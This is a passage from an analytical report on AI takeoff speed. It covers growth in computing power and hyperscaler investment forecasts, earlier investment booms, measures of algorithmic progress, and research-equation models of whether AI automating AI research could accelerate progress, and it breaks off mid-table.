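The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan, the number rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Productivity growth showed no clear trend in the United States and fell in Japan. Jones concluded that the theories were badly wrong about the effect of research on growth.

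Jones kept the idea that research drives growth but dropped the assumption that existing knowledge makes new discoveries proportionally easier. In this model, a one-off increase in the number of researchers raises productivity permanently, but growth speeds up only for a while before returning to its normal rate. Long-run growth, including the steady 2%, would then require the number of researchers to keep rising, and that number cannot forever rise faster than the population.

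Automated research would change that condition. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, the number of AI researchers depends on how many chips people build and how efficiently the software runs, and it can grow much faster than the human population. More output would pay for more AI researchers, whose discoveries would raise output again. This would restore the loop in Kremer's account of early history, with growth in the number of AI systems replacing human population growth.

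Roodman's analysis supports part of this reply. In the standard equations, if output can be reinvested to increase every input to production, including labour and technology, steady growth is almost impossible, and the economy tends either to accelerate or to shrink. Discoveries seem to be getting harder to make, but in Roodman's worked example, this alone would prevent acceleration only if the difficulty rose much more steeply than recent American data imply.

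How well the steady growth of the past century predicts growth with AI depends on how much of research AI can do. Computers took over much of the work of calculation, drafting and data analysis during the twentieth century without any lasting rise in American growth, perhaps because people still had to do the remaining steps. If some essential part of research continues to need people or slow physical experiments, more AI researchers could produce a large one-time gain, after which growth would again depend on the part that AI had not sped up. If AI can do all of it, the past century is a poor guide, because only people could do research then. Even in that case, the historical record gives no estimate of how fast the feedback between AI and research would run, since the earlier feedback between population and ideas depended on how quickly people could raise children and spread ideas.

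## Growth in computing power and the investment behind it

The supply of computing power would limit how many AI systems could do research at once. It has been growing far faster than any economy, but some of that growth comes from sources that will run out within a few years. In this section, takeoff speed means how quickly AI reaches longer time horizons, and the question is how much a slowdown in the growth of computing power would delay them.

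### Where the growth comes from

The computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Part of this growth comes from a larger world supply of computing power, because companies spend more on chips and each dollar buys more computing. The rest comes from training runs that last longer and use a larger share of the supply.

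The biggest spenders are five cloud companies known as hyperscalers: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates in *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* that their capital expenditure has grown 70% a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Meanwhile, the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year. Multiplying the two growth rates (1.7 × 1.49) gives growth of about 2.5 times a year, the same rate at which the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown since 2024. The match is closer than the data justify, since capital expenditure also pays for buildings and power equipment.

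Training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year. If the computing power used in a run grows 5-fold a year and new computing power grows 2.5-fold, the share of new computing power that goes into a single run grows by 5/(2.5 × 1.4), or about 1.4-fold a year. This estimate is rough because the figures behind it cover different periods. The result would be about 1.2-fold if we used the world's whole stock of AI chips instead, which tripled in 2025.

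| Source of growth in the largest training runs | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.7-fold | 0.77 | The size of the economy |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.49-fold | 0.58 | No known date |
| Length of the run | 1.4-fold | 0.49 | About nine months, reached around 2027 |
| Share of new computing power | about 1.4-fold | about 0.5 | The whole supply |

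Longer training runs, and the larger share of available computing power given to each, account for more than two-fifths of the growth in the largest runs, and neither trend can continue for long. Once both stop, the largest runs would grow 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, even if spending kept growing and chips kept improving at their present rates.

Run length has a limit because methods and chips improve while a run is under way, so a company that starts later can use better ones. Suppose the combined improvement is *g*-fold a year and a run must finish by a fixed date. If the run lasts *L* years, its result is proportional to

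L × g^(−L)

This is largest when *L* = 1/ln *g*. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, which makes *g* about 4.05 and the best length 8.6 months. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster progress in methods would shorten the best length, to less than six months if methods improved sixfold a year. Companies could make up for the lost growth by using more chips at once, but that would require more spending or a larger share.

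Leading AI companies can still increase their share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half. If, for example, two companies started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world supply. To keep quadrupling, they would need world spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year.

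Chip improvement has no comparable ceiling in the near future, though its pace is uneven. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then about doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The pace looks steadier over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016, which also works out to growth of 49% a year.

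These figures are based on the peak speeds listed on chips' specification sheets, which can differ greatly from useful output. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Why spending growth must slow

Spending on AI cannot grow faster than the world economy forever. JPMorgan expects AI capital expenditure of about $1.4 trillion in 2027, or about 1.2% of present world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. If spending then doubled every year, it would pass present world output in 6.4 years (log₂(120/1.4)). At the recent growth rate of 70% a year, it would take 8.4 years.

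The real limit is much lower, because people also need food, housing and everything else the economy produces. If AI investment could take at most 10% of present output and doubled every year, it would reach that limit in 3.1 years. Nobody knows what the limit is, but if it were twice as high, investment would reach it only one year later.

However, the ceiling on spending would rise if world output did. If AI caused output to double every year, spending could double every year too and remain the same share of output. That would already be a very fast takeoff by the economic measure. The ceiling therefore doesn't rule out a takeoff, but spending can't keep doubling for more than a few years unless the economy starts to grow much faster.

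A shortage of finance could stop the growth long before then. The Decoder reports an Epoch AI analysis in which the hyperscalers' capital expenditure grows by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by only 23%. On those trends, spending overtakes cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Two years later it would be 1.9 times cash flow, and the companies would have to raise nearly half the money from lenders and shareholders. They have begun to do so. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports that in one week of October 2026, Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion in equity and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds.

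Investors will provide that money only if they expect enough revenue. Vicky Redwood of the consultancy Capital Economics calculates that yearly AI revenue from outside customers must grow tenfold by 2030, or 78% a year over four years, to justify the spending that many forecasters expect (新浪财经, *凯投宏观：AI投资明年将放缓，2028年恐下滑10%*, 2026). She thinks this is possible, but only if AI disrupts existing companies and jobs much faster than it has so far. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, though from a much smaller base than the whole industry's.

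Other industries have sustained such growth for a time. Erdil (2025) points out in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that the revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. Growth then slowed about tenfold, and revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000 after inflation. Erdil expects AI revenue to slow too, which is one reason for his median forecast, made in April 2025, that full automation of remote work was about 20 years away. The internet example supports an eventual slowdown but doesn't help much in predicting when it will come. A forecaster who expected the slowdown after five years of doubling would have underestimated revenue at the end of the decade by a factor of about 32.

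### When forecasters expect the turn

Most forecasters at banks and research firms expect AI investment to grow rapidly in 2027 and then slow abruptly in 2028. JPMorgan strategists Tarek Hamid and Nathaniel Rosenbaum predict that it will nearly double in 2027 and that quarterly growth will slow sharply or stop by early 2028, according to 东方财富网's *AI资本开支狂飙进入尾声？* (2026). The bank expects the industry to spend $7 trillion on new data centres from 2027 to 2031. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as its forecast for 2027, so the total also implies that spending will stay roughly flat through 2031.

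Morgan Stanley's forecast covers only the data-centre spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The bank expects shortages of chips, land, power and labour to limit growth in 2028, and thinks the companies will already have built much of what they need for 2029 (李, *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?*). Goldman Sachs expects hyperscaler spending to grow by half in 2027, while the research firm Entext expects growth of only about 25% (文, 2026, *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*). UBS's forecast appears in a July 2026 Reuters story, which Read summarised in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*.

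| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | All AI capital expenditure | Nearly doubles, to $1.4 trillion | Growth slows sharply or stops by early in the year |
| Morgan Stanley | Data centres of four companies | Up 60%, to $1.47 trillion | Up 12%, to $1.64 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers | Up 50%, to $1.2 trillion | |
| UBS | Hyperscalers | Up 25% | Up 6% |
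| Capital Economics | AI investment | Slower growth than in 2026 | Down about 10% |

The dollar figures are hard to compare because forecasters count different companies and costs. The growth rates are easier, and for 2028 they range from a modest rise to a modest fall. A few people expect spending to stop growing sooner. Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies thinks the spending race may peak, or at least pause, in 2026, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026).

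Forecasters have recently been too cautious about this. When Epoch AI extended the 70% trend into 2026, it got $770 billion for the five hyperscalers, while analysts and the companies themselves expected slower growth. By October 2026, projections for the year had reached nearly $800 billion. Goldman Sachs's August forecast for 2027 was about $1.1 trillion, according to *AI拉升全球经济，脆弱临界点又在哪？* (高, 2026), and in November it raised that forecast to $1.2 trillion. So the shared date of 2028 for a slowdown deserves little confidence. That is also the first year beyond most companies' firm plans, so it is a natural year for analysts to choose for a slowdown that has to happen eventually.

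According to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, spending rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $154 billion in 2023, or 17% a year, and then to $777 billion in 2026, or 72% a year. The growth rate changed just after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Because this cause can be dated independently of the spending data, it supports calling the shift a regime change.

The consensus forecast is that spending will stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Growth would fall below its old rate of 17% a year, but the level of spending would stay high. If the old rate had continued after 2023, spending would reach about $450 billion in 2030. To return to that trend by then, spending would have to fall by nearly 60% from the 2027 forecast. Even Capital Economics expects nothing close to that, so all these forecasts assume slope reversion without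 level reversion.

### Limits from power, chips and construction

Shortages could slow the growth of computing power even if money remained plentiful. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, takes around two years to build. Morgan Stanley has warned that building times are lengthening to three years, according to 钛媒体's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍*. The bank also thinks about five gigawatts of American capacity could open a year late, in 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026).

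Growth in the computing capacity of the largest single AI data center may already be slowing. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The Colossus 2 site in Memphis holds the current record, with capacity equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Two more doublings would bring the record to 6 million by January 2028, but Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have only 3.7 million by then. Another company could open a larger site before that date.

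Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the bottlenecks in chip supply in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the process that joins memory and processors into one unit), not the processors themselves. Such shortages can end once suppliers build more factories, so they delay growth in computing power without permanently limiting it.

Spending also becomes a worse guide to computing power when supply is short. Morgan Stanley raised its spending forecasts by about 10% in July 2026, partly because chips had become about 20% more expensive. At those prices, a 10% larger budget buys about 8% fewer chips, so a forecaster who took the revision as a sign of faster growth in computing power would have had the direction wrong.

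Demand for computing power showed little sign of weakening in late 2026. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had sold most of its capacity through 2027. Its prices for older chips had risen by 30 to 50% in a single quarter. This is evidence against an immediate collapse, but weaker evidence about 2028, because buyers who fear a shortage reserve more than they need and much of the capacity companies have ordered has not yet opened.

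Because construction takes years, computing power will respond to a change in spending only after a delay. JPMorgan expects companies to raise much of the money in 2027 for projects in 2028. Morgan Stanley's forecast shows a similar lag. The bank expects 32 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in 2027 and 39 in 2028, according to 钛媒体's *大摩：2027年超大规模及新兴云厂商数据中心新增算力将同比激增48%*. Additions would grow by 21% in 2028, while the bank expects spending by the four largest companies to grow by only 12%.

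### What earlier booms left behind

During the British railway boom of the 1840s, spending on construction peaked in 1847 at about 7% of national output, several times the share of world output that goes to AI investment today. Railway shares had already begun to fall in 1845 and by 1850 had lost about two-thirds of their value. Annual investment also fell by more than two-thirds within a few years of its peak. Companies abandoned about a third of the lines that Parliament had approved at the height of the boom.

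The track they did build stayed in use, even on lines whose original investors had lost most of their money. Great Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843, 6,000 in 1850 and 9,000 in 1860. The network grew by about 17% a year during the boom and 4% a year in the following decade. Investment and share prices fell back, but the network never shrank towards its old size.

American telecoms companies had a similar boom after Congress opened their markets to more competition in 1996. Their yearly investment more than doubled to about $120 billion in 2000, then fell by about half by 2003. The Nasdaq share index, which included many of them, lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, went bankrupt in 2002. Most of the new optical fibre was still unused then, but it remained in the ground, and internet companies could later use it cheaply.

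AI has lost much of its funding twice. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for the British government, which then withdrew support from most university AI research. Around the same time, the American defence research agency DARPA cancelled a speech-recognition programme at Carnegie Mellon University worth about $3 million a year. The second collapse began in 1987, when cheaper desktop computers destroyed the market for machines designed to run AI programs, which had been worth about half a billion dollars a year.

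These collapses drove people out of the field, but researchers kept what they had learned. AlexNet, from 2012, used a training method that became popular in 1986 and a type of network developed in the 1980s. The long wait also shows that keeping knowledge doesn't guarantee rapid progress, since AlexNet needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1987.

These cases suggest that an investment boom can end in a crash and still leave a permanently higher level of technology. They are poor evidence of how often booms crash or how long they last, because people remember them for ending badly. The comparison with railways and fibre is also imperfect, because track and cables last for decades, whereas AI chips wear out or become uneconomic within several years. Companies must therefore keep buying chips just to maintain their computing power.

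Today's boom may last longer than those did. A paper from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, estimates that American AI infrastructure could absorb an average of 3.63% of national output through 2032. That would be a larger share than in two earlier American infrastructure booms, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). It is about half the share that British railways absorbed in 1847, but that was the peak year of a short boom.

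### What flat spending would do to computing power

If companies stopped increasing their spending, they would still buy more computing power each year because chips would keep improving. The table assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power every year, which is within the range of Epoch AI's estimates.

| Change in yearly spending | Change in newly bought computing power |
|---|---|
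| Doubles | Up 180% |
| Grows by 12% | Up 57% |
| Stays flat | Up 40% |
| Falls by 10% | Up 26% |
| Falls by 29% | No change |

If spending stayed flat, growth in the computing power added each year would slow sharply, from 180% to 40%, but companies would still add more than the year before. They would do so even if spending fell in 2028 by as much as Capital Economics predicts.

Growth in the total stock of computing power would slow more gradually. Suppose spending has doubled every year for a long time, so that the stock has grown 2.8-fold a year, and spending then stays flat. The stock would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, approaching 1.4-fold a year after that. Over the three years it would grow about fivefold, compared with 22-fold if spending had kept doubling.

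Retiring old chips would barely change this at first. If chips last five years and purchases have grown 2.8-fold a year, the chips due for retirement have less than 1% of the computing power of those bought in the latest year. The stock would shrink only if companies almost stopped buying and their existing chips then wore out. Level reversion is therefore possible for computing power in a way that it isn't for knowledge, but it would take a much deeper collapse than any of the forecasts above.

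Growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs could slow more than growth in the total stock. It is now fivefold a year, partly because the runs are getting longer and using a larger share of the stock. If both of those trends ended around the time that spending stopped growing, which is possible in 2028 or soon after, growth in the largest runs would also approach 1.4-fold a year. Their computing power would then double about once every two years, instead of 2.3 times a year as it does now.

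### How a slowdown would delay longer time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what such a slowdown would do to AI's abilities. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that algorithmic progress depends on the computing power available for experiments. Computing power therefore helps twice, by making training runs larger and by helping researchers find better methods. From 2019 to 2025, computing power and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. In their model, this implies a simple rule:

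growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

Here *c* is a constant. If the growth rate of computing power halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves, so each doubling takes twice as long.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future computing power from OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as the press reported them in 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that, and that chips would keep improving at their 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, computing power grows at about its old rate until 2028, and its growth then slows. An AI with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% chance, the delay is seven years.

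A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress they require comes after it begins. If the growth rate halves, a milestone that was one year away becomes two years away, and one that was five years away becomes ten.

To check the rule, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Methods are nearly the same within each family, so differences in ability should come mostly from computing power. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, as the rule implies. Doubling compute while keeping methods fixed multiplied the horizon by about 1.37.

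However, the line bent slightly downwards for the largest models, and the data cover only two model families. If the bend is real, each further doubling of computing power helps less, and a slowdown in its growth delays progress more. In a version of the forecast that allows for this, the slowdown delays AI's ability to complete one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

The model's most important assumption is that research labour does not limit algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues relaxed it by adding human researchers, whose number at OpenAI was growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of computing power then cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But they did not include a growing number of AI systems doing research. They say their forecast holds only until AI can speed up its own development without more computing power, if that ever happens.

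The result also depends on whether the slowdown comes before the milestone. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, has a 320-minute horizon, about five doublings short of one-month tasks. At seven months per doubling, AI reaches one-month tasks in late 2028, so a slowdown that starts earlier that year delays them. At three and a half months per doubling, it reaches them in the first half of 2027, before most forecasters expect investment to slow, and a slowdown in 2028 would delay only later milestones.

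## Algorithmic progress and research that speeds up research

Algorithmic progress could keep AI advancing after growth in computing power slows. AI could also speed up this progress more directly than any other part of AI development, because much of the work is writing code and analysing experiments. Takeoff speed here means how quickly algorithmic efficiency grows once AI does much of that work.

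### Measuring better methods

Researchers can't count ideas directly, so they measure algorithmic progress by how much computing power it saves. If a new model matches an older one with a quarter of the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold.

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study by Epoch AI and academic co-authors. They compared how well about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard texts, and fitted a formula in which prediction errors shrink as a model gets larger and trains on more text. In the formula, better methods have the same effect as multiplying the model's size and its training text by a constant factor every year. By this measure, the computing power needed for a given result halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. The 95% confidence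 interval runs from about 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year.

That figure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning and other later improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists two estimates for the whole development process, an older one of 3.5-fold a year and a newer one of tenfold.

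The rate also depends on the chosen target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the computing power needed to classify images halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88% accuracy, more than ten times as fast.

### Steady progress or a few large changes

Ho and colleagues' trend is smooth partly because their formula assumes a constant yearly gain. They also tried versions in which the benefit of a larger model or more text could change over time, and these predicted results almost as well.

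Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the trend. They trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much computing power each one saved. Most saved less than half. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM network design to the 2017 Transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient at small scale. Adding other researchers' estimates for changes the team could not test brought the total gain to about 76-fold, compared with the roughly 22,000-fold gain implied by the trend that Ho and colleagues found.

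Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that save more computing power at larger scale. One is the switch from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, whose advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold when Gundlach and colleagues set a harder target. The other is a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text. At typical 2023 budgets, the extrapolated gain is 352-fold from the switch and 3.7-fold from the correction, out of a total of about 3,360-fold. Together they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

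The extrapolation is long because the test models had fewer than 30 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Researchers have also spent little effort tuning large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling by 25% in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may have come from the Transformer, a 2017 invention that saved more each year because companies kept using more computing power. The efficiency of modern models rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at about twofold when measured against a plainer Transformer.

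The 63% figure is based on computing power growing 4.1-fold a year, so each doubling of computing power widens the gap with LSTMs by about 27%. If growth in computing power slowed to 1.4-fold a year, roughly what better chips alone would provide, the gap would widen by only 12% a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker linked algorithmic progress to computing power because researchers need it for experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the two are linked even when nobody discovers anything new.

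Another invention as important as the Transformer could still raise efficiency suddenly, but the record is little help in predicting when. If large changes arrive at random, two in 11 years is consistent with an average rate anywhere from one every 45 years to one every 18 months. The data also end in 2023, so they exclude models that reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which looks like another jump.

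### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

g = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of algorithmic efficiency, *g* is its growth rate, and *S* is research input, such as the number of researchers. The constant *c* sets the scale. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much more progress extra researchers produce. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, the same researchers produce half as much growth once efficiency has quadrupled.

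Taking logarithms gives

ln g = ln c + λ × ln S − β × ln A

Suppose research input grows at a rate *n* set by outside forces, such as hiring budgets. Then ln *S* rises by *n* a year and ln *A* rises by *g*, so

yearly change in ln g = λn − βg

This is zero when *g* equals *λn*/*β*. Growth above that rate slows, because ideas get harder to find more quickly than new researchers can make up for, and growth below it speeds up, so growth returns to *λn*/*β*.

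With *β* = 0.5, *λ* = 0.75 and *n* = 0.4, growth settles at 0.75 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.6, or 60% a year. These rates are continuously compounded, so efficiency is multiplied by e^0.6, or 1.8, over a year. Small departures from 60% shrink at a rate of *λn*, or 0.3 a year, so the equation gives a reason for slope reversion. At that rate, a departure halves in ln 2/0.3 = 2.3 years.

The effect on the level of efficiency depends on what caused the surprise. If a company doubles its research staff overnight and then goes back to hiring at the old rate, growth jumps to about 101% a year and fades back to 60%, and efficiency ends up 2.8 times as high as it would have been. If hiring speeds up permanently, so that *n* rises to 0.6, growth settles at 90%.

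If a lucky discovery doubles efficiency without any extra research, growth drops to 42% because the remaining ideas are harder to find, and the lead gradually disappears. This is level reversion, although efficiency never falls. This result assumes that researchers would eventually have found the same idea. If the discovery opens up a new line of research, it also raises *c*, and some of the lead lasts.

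### What changes when AI does the research

Suppose AI systems take over the research and run on a fixed number of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so *S* rises in proportion to *A*. Research input then grows at the rate *g* instead of the outside rate *n*:

yearly change in ln g = λg − βg = (λ − β)g

Growth accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β* and fades if it is smaller. There is no longer a normal rate to return to.

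If growth starts at 60% a year, with *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 0.5, then growth after *t* years is 0.6/(1 − 0.15*t*), which becomes infinite after 6.7 years. If *λ* is 0.25 instead, growth is 0.6/(1 + 0.15*t*) and halves to 30% after 6.7 years.

| Years after automation | *λ* = 0.75: growth rate | *λ* = 0.75: efficiency gained | *λ* = 0.25: growth rate | *λ* = 0.25: efficiency gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
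| 0 | 60% | 1-fold | 60% | 1-fold |
| 2 | 86% | 4.2-fold | 46% | 2.9-fold |
| 4 | 150% | 39-fold | 38% | 6.6-fold |
| 6 | 600% | 10,000-fold | 32% | 13-fold |

Real growth can't become infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then. The example also assumes that AI systems initially do the same amount of research as the people they replace. If they did ten times as much, growth would immediately rise 5.6-fold in the first case and reach infinity in about 14 months instead of 6.7 years. In the second case, growth would rise 1.8-fold and then fade. A takeoff could therefore begin with a burst of progress even if the feedback is too weak to sustain it.

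### Estimates of the return to research

Whether growth accelerates depends on the ratio *λ*/*β*, which economists call the return to research. Before automation, growth settles at *λn*/*β*, so dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input estimates the ratio, which is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in the example. If efficiency grew faster than research input while people did the research, the equation predicts acceleration once AI does all of it.

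The ratio is far below 1 for the American economy. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated it at about 0.32 in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), assuming that *λ* is 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho got 0.25 from the same data in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), but found only weak evidence that the measured number of researchers affected productivity at all.

Estimates for software are higher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones from 2025 by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

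| Field | Central estimate of *λ*/*β* | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American productivity | 0.32 | | Bloom and co-authors |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Several areas of software | | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
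| AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

The central estimates for AI are all above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. The results depend heavily on who counts as a researcher. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86 at leading AI companies. Research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% a year, which would give a ratio of about 4.4. Counting the computing power used for experiments as a research input would lower the ratio to 0.8.

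Efficiency growth is just as uncertain. Tadepalli's 0.92 is a weighted average of four rates between 0.09 and 1.17. The lowest, from Gundlach and colleagues, counts only improvements that help equally at every scale. Using it alone would give a ratio of about 0.1.

The low rate is especially relevant because the equation for automated research holds the number of chips fixed. Improvements that help only in ever larger training runs would then stop adding much. But the low rate may be too pessimistic. The Transformer already raised efficiency about 77-fold at 2017 budgets, so another invention like it could greatly raise efficiency without any new chips. Researchers who couldn't expand their training runs would also look harder for improvements that didn't depend on larger ones.

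Even an exact value for *λ*/*β* would not determine how fast a takeoff would be. When efficiency and research input both grow steadily, only the ratio can be estimated from the data, not *λ* or *β* separately. In the American record, efficiency and research input are so closely correlated that, by Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb, 67 years of data are only about as useful as three for separating the exponents. With a ratio of 1.5 and initial efficiency growth of 60% a year, growth becomes infinite after 6.7 years if *β* is 0.5 but after 33 years if it is 0.1. If *λ* can't exceed 1, the shortest possible time is five years, unless automation also brings a sudden increase in research input.

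### When AI does only part of the research

AI already contributes to AI research, but people still do some of it. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises research input by *s*%, while the human contribution keeps growing at the rate *n*. The equation becomes

yearly change in ln g = λn − (β − λs)g

An *s* of 0 gives the original equation. If *s* is positive but *λs* is less than *β*, the growth rate still settles, but at a higher level, *λn*/(*β* − *λs*). With *β* = 0.5, *λ* = 0.75 and *n* = 0.4, an *s* of one-third doubles the settled rate from 60% to 120%, and an *s* of one-half quadruples it to 240%. If *s* is two-thirds or more, the growth rate never settles. A doubling of the growth rate could therefore be the start of an explosion or a move to a faster but steady rate.

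Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the feedback in September 2026. In the notation used here, growth sustains its own acceleration if *s* × *λ*/*β* is greater than 1. They take *λ*/*β* to be about 1, because efficiency and research input have each roughly tripled every year. They also estimate that a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each extra point would have to increase research effort by about 15% to reach that threshold.

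They estimated the actual increase by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive by 2026, while its benefit in early 2025 was unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the feedback is a little over half as strong as needed.

The true figure could be lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and faster coding doesn't speed up every part of research. It could be higher, because 9% is an average and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine points, the feedback would already be at the threshold. The calculation also predates METR's October assessment of progress at Anthropic.

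Tadepalli separates two requirements that a single value of *s* combines. AI must become efficient enough for the same chips to do much more research, and it must do a growing share of research tasks. Otherwise, the people working on the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. Tadepalli estimates the return at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the share of tasks, and both must exceed 1 for growth to keep accelerating.

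The estimate for tasks combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's test tasks. It implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still have to do. That figure comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours, so it is weak evidence about research projects that take months.

In simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, both requirements held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest, so better measurements of efficiency could change the conclusion completely. The model also assumes that people always do some of the research, and it leaves out the possibility of AI with better judgement than any human researcher, which is important in the AI Futures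 Project's forecasts.

AI may also speed up only some kinds of improvement. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the amount one of them needs by a factor of ten. Total computing use falls by 45%, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency, and even cutting that process's use to zero would only double efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. A growth spurt can look like self-reinforcing growth while it lasts, but it stalls unless AI also improves the other process.

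### Whether experiments hold back AI researchers

The main objection to a rapid takeoff driven by software alone is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. A million AI researchers with the same chips as a thousand human researchers could think of more experiments, but they couldn't run more at the same scale. Research input would then rise much more slowly than the number of AI researchers.

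The strength of this objection depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases and computing power stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |
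| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 1.98-fold | 2.0-fold |
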